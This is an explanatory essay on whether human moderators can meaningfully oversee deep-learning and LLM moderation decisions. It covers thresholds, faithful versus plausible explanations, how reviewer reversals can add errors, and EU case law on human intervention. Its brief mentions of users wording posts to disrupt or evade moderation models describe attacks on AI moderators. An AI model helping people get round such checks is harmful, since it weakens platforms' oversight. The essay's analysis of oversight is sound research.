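# Can human moderators oversee deep-learning decisions they cannot explain?

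## How a deep-learning moderation decision is made and what the reviewer sees

Content moderation is how online platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat enforce their rules against hate speech, threats, nudity, fraud and much else. When a post breaks a rule, the platform may delete it, show it to fewer people or disable the account behind it. Users upload far more than any staff could review, so software does most of the moderation. Much of that software uses deep-learning models, which have millions or billions of adjustable numbers (weights) that engineers set by training the models on examples.

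A moderator, or reviewer, is a person who decides whether a post or account breaks the platform's rules, either before enforcement or on appeal. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the largest platforms, models now do the first round of moderation, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals and label training data. Platforms and lawmakers count on those people to catch the models' mistakes. But a reviewer usually cannot trace why a model acted against a particular post, and often neither can the engineers who trained it. How much this matters depends a good deal on when in the process the reviewer sees the case and what the screen shows.

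### One post, from upload to appeal

*Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Calabrese, Ross and Lapata, 2022) uses the post "immigrants are parasites" to illustrate a rule based on Facebook's. The rule bans dehumanising comparisons aimed at people for a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity, religion or immigration status.

Before any model scores the post, the platform can use matching software to compare its text, images, audio and video with items the platform has already ruled against. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes removal as the usual result of an exact or near-identical match. A platform can also send the match to a reviewer for confirmation, according to *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association. A match is easy to explain because the software repeats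 an earlier ruling, and anyone who doubts the result can look up the earlier item.

If the list holds no copy of our sentence, the post goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely a post is to break a rule. Often there is a separate score for each kind of harm. ROOST, which publishes the open-source moderation tool Coop, explains in *OpenAI Moderation API* how a platform can plug in a service that returns one number between 0 and 1 for hate, another for threatening hate, and others for further categories. Suppose the hate score is 0.92 (an invented figure). This can be read as a 92% chance that the post breaks the rule only if somebody has compared the classifier's scores with human rulings and found that about 92 in every 100 posts with that score were violations. Engineers call this property calibration, and a network does not have it automatically.

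Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that makes the prediction and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. The prediction leads to action through a threshold, the score above which the platform removes a post or sends it to a reviewer. A sample rule in ROOST's documentation, "Block Hate Speech", fires above 0.8. Under that rule, our post could be removed before anyone had seen it. A more cautious platform might remove posts automatically only above 0.95 and send those between 0.6 and 0.95 to its reviewers, in which case the same post would wait for a person. Lower thresholds catch more violations but also more innocent posts.

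Explaining why the platform removed an item therefore requires explaining both why the platform set its threshold at 0.8 and why the classifier produced a score of 0.92. A manager can explain the threshold, perhaps with a chart of past errors, but the score is harder to explain.

Posts that need human review go into a queue. Meta reports that Facebook's software orders them by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to violate the rules. User reports go into the same system, but Meta says the software may decide on a reported post without human review if it can analyse the content. Platforms also differ in which rules they automate. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the social network Bluesky, software applies the labels for pornography, nudity and graphic media, while human moderators apply those for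 rudeness, intolerance and threats. A person would probably have reviewed our post there.

If the ruling is "violation", the platform enforces it. Penalty points can also add up against the account. In an example from ROOST, 5 points put a user in line for manual review, 10 restrict posting for a time, and 20 bring a ban, so a ban can result from a series of earlier rulings. EU law requires platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The user can then appeal, and a Facebook user who loses may be able to go on to the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions.

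When Facebook's reviewers find a violation, they mark which policy it broke, and Meta trains its models on those labels. A reviewer who wrongly agrees with the classifier therefore leaves the error uncorrected and may also add a training example that reinforces it.

### Labelled posts or a written policy

Engineers train a conventional classifier on posts that people have labelled as violating the policy or not. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its scores fit the labels. The model never receives the policy itself, so it learns about hate speech only from how people labelled the posts.

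Calabrese and colleagues show that labelled examples can leave it unclear which rule a model should learn. A model might learn from two posts, "Immigrants are parasites", which is abusive, and "I love artists", which is not, and then have to classify "Artists are parasites". The two examples don't show whether the first post is abusive because of the group or the insult. Two more examples, "I hate artists" (not abusive) and "I hate immigrants" (abusive), suggest that the new post is not abusive. This is correct, because the policy does not protect professions. But a model could reach the same answer through a bad rule, such as treating posts with the word "immigrants" as abusive unless they also say something nice. Calabrese and colleagues think a bias towards group words follows naturally from how engineers set the task, and often gives the correct answer.

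A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on text that can read a written policy, rule on a post and give reasons. In an approach called "policy-as-prompt", the platform puts the policy into the model's instructions, adds the post and asks for a ruling. The model is therefore given the information that immigration status is a protected characteristic and being an artist is not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, was built for this purpose. It takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and colleagues note that when the policy changes, the platform can now edit a sentence instead of having to retrain a model.

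They also warn against treating the prompt as a set of hard rules, because a policy in a prompt influences the output but does not bind it as program code would. The company that built the LLM has usually placed its own instructions above the platform's, and users can write posts designed to disrupt the model. The length of the policies is another problem. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

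LLMs cost more and run more slowly than small classifiers, so platforms tend to combine them. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which small, fast models handle most posts and an LLM handles ambiguous ones, such as sarcasm or a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Meta has also begun moving to what it calls more advanced AI systems (*Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026). The most visible difference for the reviewer is that an LLM can supply a paragraph of reasons, whereas a classifier supplies a label and a number.

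### On the reviewer's screen

Coop, whose documentation is public, gives a fair picture of the reviewer's working environment. According to ROOST's *Manual Review & Enforcement*, a job in Coop's review console shows the post, when it was reported, who reported it and why, and how many reports there are. The reviewer can open the user's account, other posts by the same user and the text of the policy. The console also lists the possible decisions: ignore, move to another queue, or take one of the actions the platform has set up. After the reviewer chooses, the next job loads.

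The list of reports in Bluesky's tool, Ozone, includes a priority score and the account's strike count, as AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* explains. Some of Facebook's reviewers have software that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, with pop-up definitions. Meta's *How review teams work* mentions further background in some cases, for instance on a word that one speaker uses as an insult and another uses with pride, and reviewers can pass difficult posts to specialists. All of this information is about the post, the people involved and the rule, not the inner workings of the model that flagged the post.

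In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) worked with 25 professional moderators from Snapchat, who took an average of 18.14 seconds to judge each short English text. At that pace, a moderator working without a pause would review nearly 200 posts an hour. When only the post was on screen, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds and the slowest 45.03. Eighteen seconds is too short to consult a 26,000-word policy, so experienced moderators rely on their memory of the rules, and any information shown beside the post has to be useful at a glance.

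### Why nobody can simply read the network

Some models are readable. For example, a model might give every word a fixed weight, add the weights to a constant, and convert the sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). If "immigrants" has a weight of 1.4, "are" 0 and "parasites" 2.5, and the constant is −1.5, then "immigrants are parasites" has a sum of 2.4 and a score of 0.92. Anyone with the list of weights can see that "parasites" contributed most, and can work out that "artists are parasites", with "artists" at 0, would score 0.73. They might also notice a defect, which is that "parasites" adds the same 2.5 in a post about tapeworms as in an insult.

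A deep network avoids that defect, but its scores are harder to explain. It turns each word into a list of several hundred numbers, then recalculates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer mixes in numbers from the other words through weighted sums, then applies a step that is not a simple sum and that passes some values on while damping others. After the last layer, something like the formula above produces a score. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that engineers have often adapted for moderation, has about 110 million weights in its smaller version. It stores a list of numbers for each word or word fragment, but it has no entry for the rule on dehumanising comparisons. Whatever the network has learned of that rule is spread across weights that are also used to score recipes and football results, and what "parasites" adds to the score depends on all the words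 around it. An engineer could print out every multiplication behind the 0.92 without finding a reason that a moderator would recognise.

Here, "black box" means a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, even with full access to it. The term is also often used for two other obstacles, which have different remedies.

One source of opacity is secrecy. Snapchat did not allow Calabrese and colleagues to publish its internal policies, and Bluesky does not disclose the rules that its human moderators apply. Platforms may also withhold thresholds and prompts for fear that users will word their posts to evade them. Disclosure would end the secrecy, but it would not make the network's decisions understandable. Anyone can download all 31 billion weights of Gemma 4, an open-weight model that Majumdar and colleagues tested as a moderator, and still not know why it made a particular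 decision about a post.

Reviewers may also lack training. Someone who has never learned what a threshold is, or that a score of 0.92 need not mean a 92% probability, will misread even the information they have. An afternoon course could fix that. But even an expert who examined the model's 110 million weights would be little better able than the moderator to explain its decision.

### Explanations, and two ways to judge them

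People cannot read the model's path to a decision, so researchers have built methods that produce shorter accounts. Many of these accounts are post-hoc explanations, which a separate method generates after the decision is made.

Feature attribution gives each word or image region a numerical share of the score. The toy model's weights provide these shares directly, but a deep network needs a further calculation to estimate them. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the input that reverses the ruling. In the toy model, replacing "immigrants" with "artists" lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.73, which is enough to reverse the ruling if the threshold is 0.8.

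A rationale gives reasons, in words or highlighted text, and can come from a person or a model. It can be generic, such as the standard wording of the rule, or specific to the post. In a specific rationale, Calabrese and colleagues tag "immigrants" as both the target and the protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as the dehumanising comparison. An LLM can give similar reasons in free text, before or after its ruling. Reasons given first become part of the input the model uses to produce the ruling, so they are not strictly post-hoc, but it is still unclear how much the ruling depends on them.

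Inspecting the network's internals is more like laboratory work. Researchers search the intermediate numbers for patterns that correlate with a concept, such as "insult", and then change those numbers to see whether the score changes.

Designers can also build the explanation into the decision. The model in Calabrese and colleagues' 2022 paper first marks the parts of a post that fill the slots of a rule: target, protected characteristic, dehumanising comparison. A fixed procedure then finds a violation only if every slot is full and the post's author has not distanced themselves from the message. A reviewer can check that last step by hand, but a neural network still marks the slots.

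An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the model's output. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Hate-speech classifiers have been documented flagging posts because they contain a group word such as "women" or "gay". Suppose our classifier does this with "immigrants", and the word alone accounts for nearly all of the 0.92. The rationale "compares a protected group to parasites" is then plausible, and even gives the right ground for removal under the policy, but it is not faithful. Moderators would think the faithful explanation, "contains the word *immigrants*", was a poor reason for removal. But they could tell from it that "immigrants are welcome here" might also be removed, which the plausible explanation would give them no reason to suspect.

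A faithful explanation can still accompany a wrong ruling. If the post instead read "It's nonsense to say that immigrants are parasites", the classifier might again score it 0.92 because of the last three words. An attribution highlighting those words would be faithful, but it could also persuade a moderator with 18 seconds to confirm the removal. That would be overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. In a fresh review, the reviewer instead applies the rule directly to the content, without relying on the model's reasons. That reviewer would read the sentence from the beginning, see that the writer rejects the insult, and restore the post without learning anything about the network.

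## The conceptual argument over whether oversight requires explanation

If a reviewer can restore an innocent post while knowing nothing about the network, it is not obvious why oversight should need explanations at all. Many people nevertheless think it does. Their argument has four steps:

1. An overseer has to tell the model's wrong rulings from its right ones.
2. To do that, the overseer needs access to the model's reasons.
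3. A black box gives nobody that access.
4. So human oversight of a black box is empty. A person is present but catches mistakes only by luck.

The first step is close to a definition of the job. The third follows from what a black box is, unless a faithful post-hoc explanation can fill the gap. Most of the dispute is about the second step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, defend something like it for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or making payments. They argue that people who review only an agent's output will miss errors, and that a human in the loop helps only if that person can "independently see into the loop". This is persuasive for agents, because an agent that deletes the wrong file halfway through a task may still produce a tidy final report. But a moderator reviewing a removed post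 has to judge whether it breaks the rule, and can look at the post itself to do so.

### Judging the post instead of the model

"Immigrants are parasites" breaks the rule on dehumanising comparisons because of the wording of the post and the rule, regardless of how a network arrived at its score of 0.92. A moderator who has the post and knows the policy can check the decision without knowing how the network reached it, much as a teacher can mark a sum by working it out without seeing the pupil's notes.

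Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, test whether somebody is judging in this way by asking whether they could, in principle, have reached the same judgement by means independent of the system. A moderator doing a fresh review could, but one who only asks whether the highlighted words look bad enough is checking the model's reasons. People can also lose this independence over time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose idea of a dangerous case has come to follow a warning system's alerts, even when the clinician overrules it. A moderator who has confirmed a classifier's flags for two years might likewise have learned to identify hate speech as the classifier does, so even a fresh review would repeat some of its mistakes.

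Fresh review also requires the reviewer to do the whole job again, so the model saves no work on that post. The result is only as good as the reviewer's understanding of the language, the context and the rule.

There are also rulings that nobody can check by reading the posts carefully. Suppose a platform disables an account for belonging to a network of fake accounts, but the account has posted only pictures of dogs. The model relied on login times, shared devices and the pace of friend requests, none of which appears on the reviewer's screen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. This reviewer lacks the right information, however attentive they are.

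The reviewer lacks evidence, which is not quite the same as an explanation. "This account shares a phone with 40 accounts that the platform has banned" is a fact that a reviewer can check and weigh (perhaps the phone belongs to a repair shop). But if the model used 2,000 such signals, nobody can check them all, and the reviewer needs to know which ones mattered. An explanation could help if it is faithful, but a list of the wrong signals would lead the reviewer to check irrelevant facts. So the second step of the argument is sound for some account bans, but not for a post that a reviewer can judge from its text.

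Reviewers who see posts one at a time can also miss patterns. A classifier that reacts to the word "immigrants" might remove hundreds of friendly posts. If a different reviewer restores each one, they have all done their job properly, but none of them knows about the fault. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give an example from hiring, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) also use in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. A system invites 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men to interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. By the developer's own standard that may signal unfairness, even if no single rejection looks wrong. With groups this small, the gap is one person and could easily be chance, but a gap between 300 and 400 out of 1,000 could not easily be chance. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that somebody still has to decide whether the gap is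 unfair, and ask whether the employer's overseer has to accept the developer's standard.

An explanation is probably more useful to a developer with a month of data than to a moderator with 18 seconds. An analyst could find the fault with "immigrants" without any explanation, by comparing how often reviewers reverse removals of posts with and without the word. But the analyst would first have to think of testing that word, and feature attributions from thousands of posts might suggest it. In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement*, Griffin and Stallman (2024) want policy experts to study representative samples of rulings instead of having moderators glance at every complaint, and they think these experts need to understand what triggers the flags. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic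 oversight, in which developers watch a model's behaviour in aggregate and may retrain it.

### Nine reasons to involve a person

The four-step argument assumes that the person is there to catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons policymakers might want a person involved in an algorithm's decision, and complain that policymakers rarely specify which reason they have in mind. The table's first two columns give their list, and the third applies it to moderation.

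| Role | Purpose | Does the person need an explanation of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Not for a post they can read; often for hidden evidence or bias across many posts |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No, but they must notice the failure |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Yes, unless they decide afresh and give their own reasons |
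| Dignitary | Treat the affected person with respect | Not for the contact itself, but perhaps to answer questions |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Enough to make the blame fair |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | No |
| Interface | Help users deal with the system | Yes, if users ask why the model acted |

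One person often fills several of these roles. Griffin and Stallman, who worked from an earlier, six-role version of the list, consider correction, justification and the interface role the most relevant to moderation. They doubt that having a badly paid worker glance at someone's post serves that person's dignity. They want people who lose a whole account to get much more, including real communication with a moderator.

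Crootof and colleagues bring in explanation when they discuss the justificatory role. They write that a person who cannot explain the algorithm's basis for a decision offers "little more than a post hoc rationalization". This criticism is fair to a reviewer who confirms a flag and then looks for a reason to put on the form, but less fair to one who has done a fresh review, because the ruling is then the reviewer's own.

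A moderator's own reasons may be no better than a model's, because people also reconstruct reasons after deciding. An experienced moderator may recognise "immigrants are parasites" as a violation almost at once and put the reason into words only when the form asks for one. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green also reviews evidence that judges and others change how they decide in response to an algorithm without noticing. A moderator may sincerely write "dehumanising comparison" when the decision was based mainly on the 0.92 score on the screen. If platforms accept reconstructed reasons from people, it seems arbitrary to reject them from models.

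The objection holds when people use reasons to check a single ruling. Anyone can compare a stated reason, such as "dehumanising comparison aimed at immigrants", with the post and the rule, regardless of whether a person or an LLM wrote it, or whether they wrote it before or after deciding. But the objection fails when people use reasons to predict later rulings, because only a faithful explanation helps with that. People's explanations of their own decisions are also unreliable for prediction, but a moderator's recurring error affects the posts in one queue, while a classifier's affects every post it scores. Neumann and colleagues add that an LLM cannot take responsibility for its rulings, however faithful its explanations, so they think it should only assist people.

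The objection is also a problem for defenders of fresh review. If people reconstruct their reasons, a well-written reason does not prove that the reviewer judged the post independently. A platform that wants independent judgement would do better to hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

### How much the overseer has to know

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and propose four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

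- **Causal power.** The overseer can change what happens. If a moderator presses "restore" and the post stays down, the moderator has only a pseudo-option.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including the risks, the available actions and their likely effects.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can work so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
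- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk. A moderator who cares only about clearing the queue does not meet this condition.

Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It follows that a moderator who must confirm a ban based on signals they cannot see is not responsible for getting it wrong, even if the platform later blames them. Crootof and colleagues call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame as the front of a car takes the force of a crash.

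In this account, explanation is one possible aid to epistemic access, along with training on known errors, expertise in the subject and enough time. Sterz and colleagues say that overseers need only enough knowledge to achieve their aims, not perfect knowledge, and a moderator with the post and the policy may well have enough. That counts against the second step as a general rule, but the account does not settle particular cases because "enough" is deliberately vague. Gaube and colleagues allow that explainability may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, but report that it has had limited effect and does not guarantee understanding.

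A platform could instead judge oversight by its results. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, rather than being a symbolic gesture. By that standard, the platform has to count errors with and without reviewers, because showing that reviewers have a way to intervene, a policy and good intentions isn't enough.

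### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021) thinks most oversight would fail such a count. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They accept bad advice, overrule good advice, and do no better when they get explanations. The second is that promising human oversight therefore makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt, and the person who operated it gets the blame when it causes harm.

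Green cites the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongfully arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors responsible because they chose to use it. A platform could likewise deflect criticism of a poor classifier by blaming its reviewers. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly criticizes AI developers who offer a human in the loop as reassurance when nobody has examined what that human's oversight involves.

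Green accepts the four-step argument's conclusion that much oversight is empty, but for different reasons. If the only problem were that overseers cannot see the model's reasons, better explanations would solve it. Green doesn't expect better explanations to solve it, and proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing, show by experiment that people can oversee it, and win public approval.

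One reply is that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught automated errors, and Green mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations made by the software alone were wrong, compared with 44% of those that a person also reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still too high to be a good argument for human review.

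Another reply is that moderators often make a different kind of decision from the ones Green discusses. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own, and many of the examples given are forecasts, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge cannot find that answer in the case file, but a moderator can often tell from a post whether it breaks the rules. In a fresh review, the moderator also makes their own judgement instead of assessing the model's. Green's argument still applies fully to the account with the dog pictures.

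Baum and Laux suggest a third reply, which is to add layers of review. If frontline reviewers are too close to the system to be independent, someone at a higher level can examine its overall behaviour. Green could accept most of this, since Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment of a particular decision.

Scale also makes Green's remedy harder to apply to platforms. Green says if an algorithm needs many overrides and cannot be improved, the agency should stop using it. Griffin and Stallman note that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. Without software, most of those items would get no review. Platforms therefore have a good reason to automate, but this does not excuse reassuring users with a review process that doesn't work.

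### When reversals add errors

Green also criticises official guidance that treats frequent overriding as a sign of meaningful oversight. Overrides can introduce errors as well as correct them, which supports the criticism. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 posts for removal and 100 of the flags are wrong. Reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. They restore 60 posts that broke no rules and miss 40, but they also restore 45 of the 900 that did break the rules. Their 105 reversals reduce the number of errors by only 15, from 100 to 85.

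Then engineers improve the classifier so that only 20 of the 1,000 flags are wrong. The reviewers, as skilled as before, restore 12 of the 20 innocent posts and miss 8. They also wrongly restore 49 of the 980 violating posts, so their review raises the number of errors from 20 to 57.

In general, let *w* be the share of flags that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong flags that reviewers reverse, and *f* the share of right flags that they reverse. Review reduces errors only if *wh* > (1 − *w*)*f*, or equivalently *w* > *f*/(*h* + *f*). These reviewers therefore reduce errors when more than about 7.7% of flags are wrong (0.05/0.65) and add errors when fewer are. A platform with an accurate classifier can get more from them by sending them only the posts on which the classifier is most often wrong.

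This treats all errors as equally bad, which they may not be. In the second case, the reviewers prevent 12 wrongful removals and cause 49 wrongful restorations, so review is still worthwhile if a wrongful removal does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongful restoration. That might be true for a satirical post but not for a death threat.

The number of reversals is a poor guide to whether review helps. Reviewers overturn 105 flags in the first case and 61 in the second, but an auditor who saw only those totals could not tell that review had helped in one case and done harm in the other.

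Langer and colleagues analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a signal from noise. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to AI advice, explains its two main quantities. Sensitivity is how well a person makes that distinction, which here means telling wrong flags from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before acting. The paper reports that an AI tool's design can shift the criterion while overall performance looks the same, and that expertise does not protect people from this shift.

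An explanation might affect either quantity. If every flag comes with a confident paragraph of reasons, reviewers may become less likely to reverse any of them. The table uses invented reversal rates to compare this effect with a real gain in sensitivity.

| Reviewers | Errors if 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong | Errors if 20 of 1,000 flags are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| No review | 100 | 20 |
| Reverse 60% of wrong flags, 5% of right ones | 85 | 57 |
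| Same sensitivity, more cautious: 44% and 2% | 74 | 31 |
| Better sensitivity: 80% and 1% | 29 | 14 |

Being more cautious about reversing flags helps these reviewers in both cases, since they were reversing too many correct ones. But with the accurate classifier they still do worse than no review. In the standard version of the theory, which models the evidence as two bell curves of equal width, even the ideal criterion would reduce their errors only from 20 to about 19. To make far fewer errors, they have to get better at telling wrong flags from right ones. An explanation helps with that only if it looks different for wrong flags than for right ones. For example, "Compares a protected group to parasites" would have to persuade reviewers when the post is an insult but not when it rejects one.

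## What the law requires of human intervention

The EU's rules on moderation mostly give users the right to receive reasons, to complain and, for some decisions, to have a person involved. They do not require a platform to show that its reviewers can tell wrong flags from right ones. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms handle content and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data, so both can apply to the same account ban.

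### Reasons, complaints and error rates under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allows a platform to remove a post saying "immigrants are parasites" before anyone has seen it. The platform's main duties to the user begin after it removes the post.

Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or rule the platform applied, why the content breaks it, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also disclose any use of automated means to find the content or decide what to do about it. The requirement has some exceptions, such as for bulk deceptive advertising.

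For our post, the platform could write that its software found the post and removed it under the rule on dehumanising comparisons, because the post likens immigrants to parasites. The notice would not include the classifier's score, the threshold or a list of the words that affected the score. Article 17 requires the platform to explain why the post breaks the rule, which it can do without knowing why the classifier gave the post a score of 0.92.

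If the classifier had reacted only to the word "immigrants", the notice would be plausible but not faithful, yet it might still comply with Article 17. A user could object that the platform must also state the facts it relied on, and that its software relied on a single word. The article's wording doesn't clearly settle this. It does require reasons precise enough for the user to use the available remedies effectively, but a user who wants to argue that a post is harmless needs to know which rule the platform applied more than how the network classified the post.

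Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff, and not entirely by software. Small companies are generally exempt.

Griffin and Stallman argue on Verfassungsblog that the Act does not require a person to look at every complaint. They stress the word "supervision" and point out that recital 58, in the Act's explanatory preamble, makes complaint-handling "systems" subject to human review, not individual complaints. On their reading, staff could supervise the system as a whole and study samples of its decisions.

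This reading fits the preamble better than it fits the article. Article 20(6) is about decisions, and if software alone rejects a complaint, that decision seems to rest solely on automated means, even if an expert audits the software every month. The stricter reading would require a person to contribute something to each decision, but the article doesn't specify whether that person must review the complaint afresh or may just confirm the software's output.

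Article 15 comes closer to requiring platforms to measure results. They must publish a report at least once a year on their automated moderation, with indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. The largest platforms must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by EU language, which matters because a classifier that works well in English may work poorly in Maltese.

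The article does not define an error, though, and the reported rate can vary greatly with the definition. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 flags were wrong and reviewers reversed 105. A platform that counted every reversal as an error would report 10.5%, close to the true 10%. With the improved classifier, only 20 flags were wrong but reviewers reversed 61, so the platform would report 6.1% instead of the true 2%. If it counted only successful appeals, it would miss the errors that users never appealed. Article 15 also does not require platforms to report an error rate for their reviewers, so readers cannot tell from the report whether human review removes errors or adds them.

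### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A platform would probably rely on its contract with the user.

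Where the contract or consent exception to Article 22 applies, the organisation must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU expects the same minimum from laws that authorise automated decisions. So a platform can involve a human moderator before it bans an account, in which case Article 22 may not apply, or it can ban the account automatically under an exception and offer human intervention afterwards.

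The rulings below interpret the original wording of Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the prohibition as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It concerned the prohibition and its exceptions, not the right to human intervention in paragraph 3. Lawmakers may since have adopted the change, so the current wording may differ from the one the rulings interpret.

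A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person is involved. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a CJEU case usually known as SCHUFA, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

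The CJEU held that SCHUFA's production of a credit score was itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain that decision, and the lender generally could not explain the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

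By analogy, a platform might not avoid Article 22 by having a person review each score before a ban. If reviewers disable nearly every account that scores above 0.9, the score may already be the decision. The analogy is closest when an outside company supplies the score, as one did for the lender. But the CJEU was ruling on credit scores, and it took the lender's reliance on the score as given and set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because reviewers who confirm 98% of flags may be deferring to the classifier or may be agreeing with one that is right 98% of the time.

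In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers at Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software found signs of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the staff's role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge these employees had, and the court also noted the lack of personal contact with the drivers.

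This is probably the most useful of the rulings for judging a review team, because it requires the company to show what its reviewers contribute. A platform that can prove only that somebody pressed "confirm" is in a weak position. But the court was deciding only whether Uber had proved its case, so it did not specify what the staff should have known. The drivers had also lost work, which is much easier to show as a significant effect than the loss of one post.

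### An account that vanished from search

A later Amsterdam case concerned content moderation itself. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist, posted on X about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child sexual abuse material. The post linked to a news article and contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and hid his account and posts from search results. X did not tell Mekić, who found out from other users. Five days after the post, X reviewed the restriction, decided it was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him.

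Mekić asked X for his personal data and for an explanation of any automated decisions. X referred him to its privacy policy, and he went to court. X argued that people had set the detection system's parameters, so the decision was not automated. Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the city's district court, rejected this because nobody had taken part in the decision to restrict the account. The court held that human intervention requires a person who reviews the restriction, has the authority to change it, and takes all relevant data into account.

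The court also found that the restriction could affect Mekić significantly, even though it lasted only days, because he used the account to promote himself professionally. An association with child abuse could also have had grave consequences if X had reported him to the American organisation that collects such reports. The court found insufficient evidence that X had done so. The ruling suggests that hiding an account can fall under Article 22 even without a permanent ban, but it doesn't follow that every post removal does.

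The definition of human intervention would exclude a moderator who can only pass cases on, and one who must confirm a ban without seeing the login records behind it. Its requirements resemble two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge of the situation. But the court did not apply the definition to the review that ended the restriction, because the dispute was about access to information. It faulted X for failing to inform the account holder, not for restricting his account while it investigated.

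A day later the same court ruled for Mekić in a separate case under the DSA. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that X had failed to give him a clear and specific statement of reasons. As far as Leerssen knew when writing *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), this was the first ruling to apply Article 17 to shadow banning (hiding a user's content without telling them) and the first to award damages under the DSA.

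### What the user can demand to know

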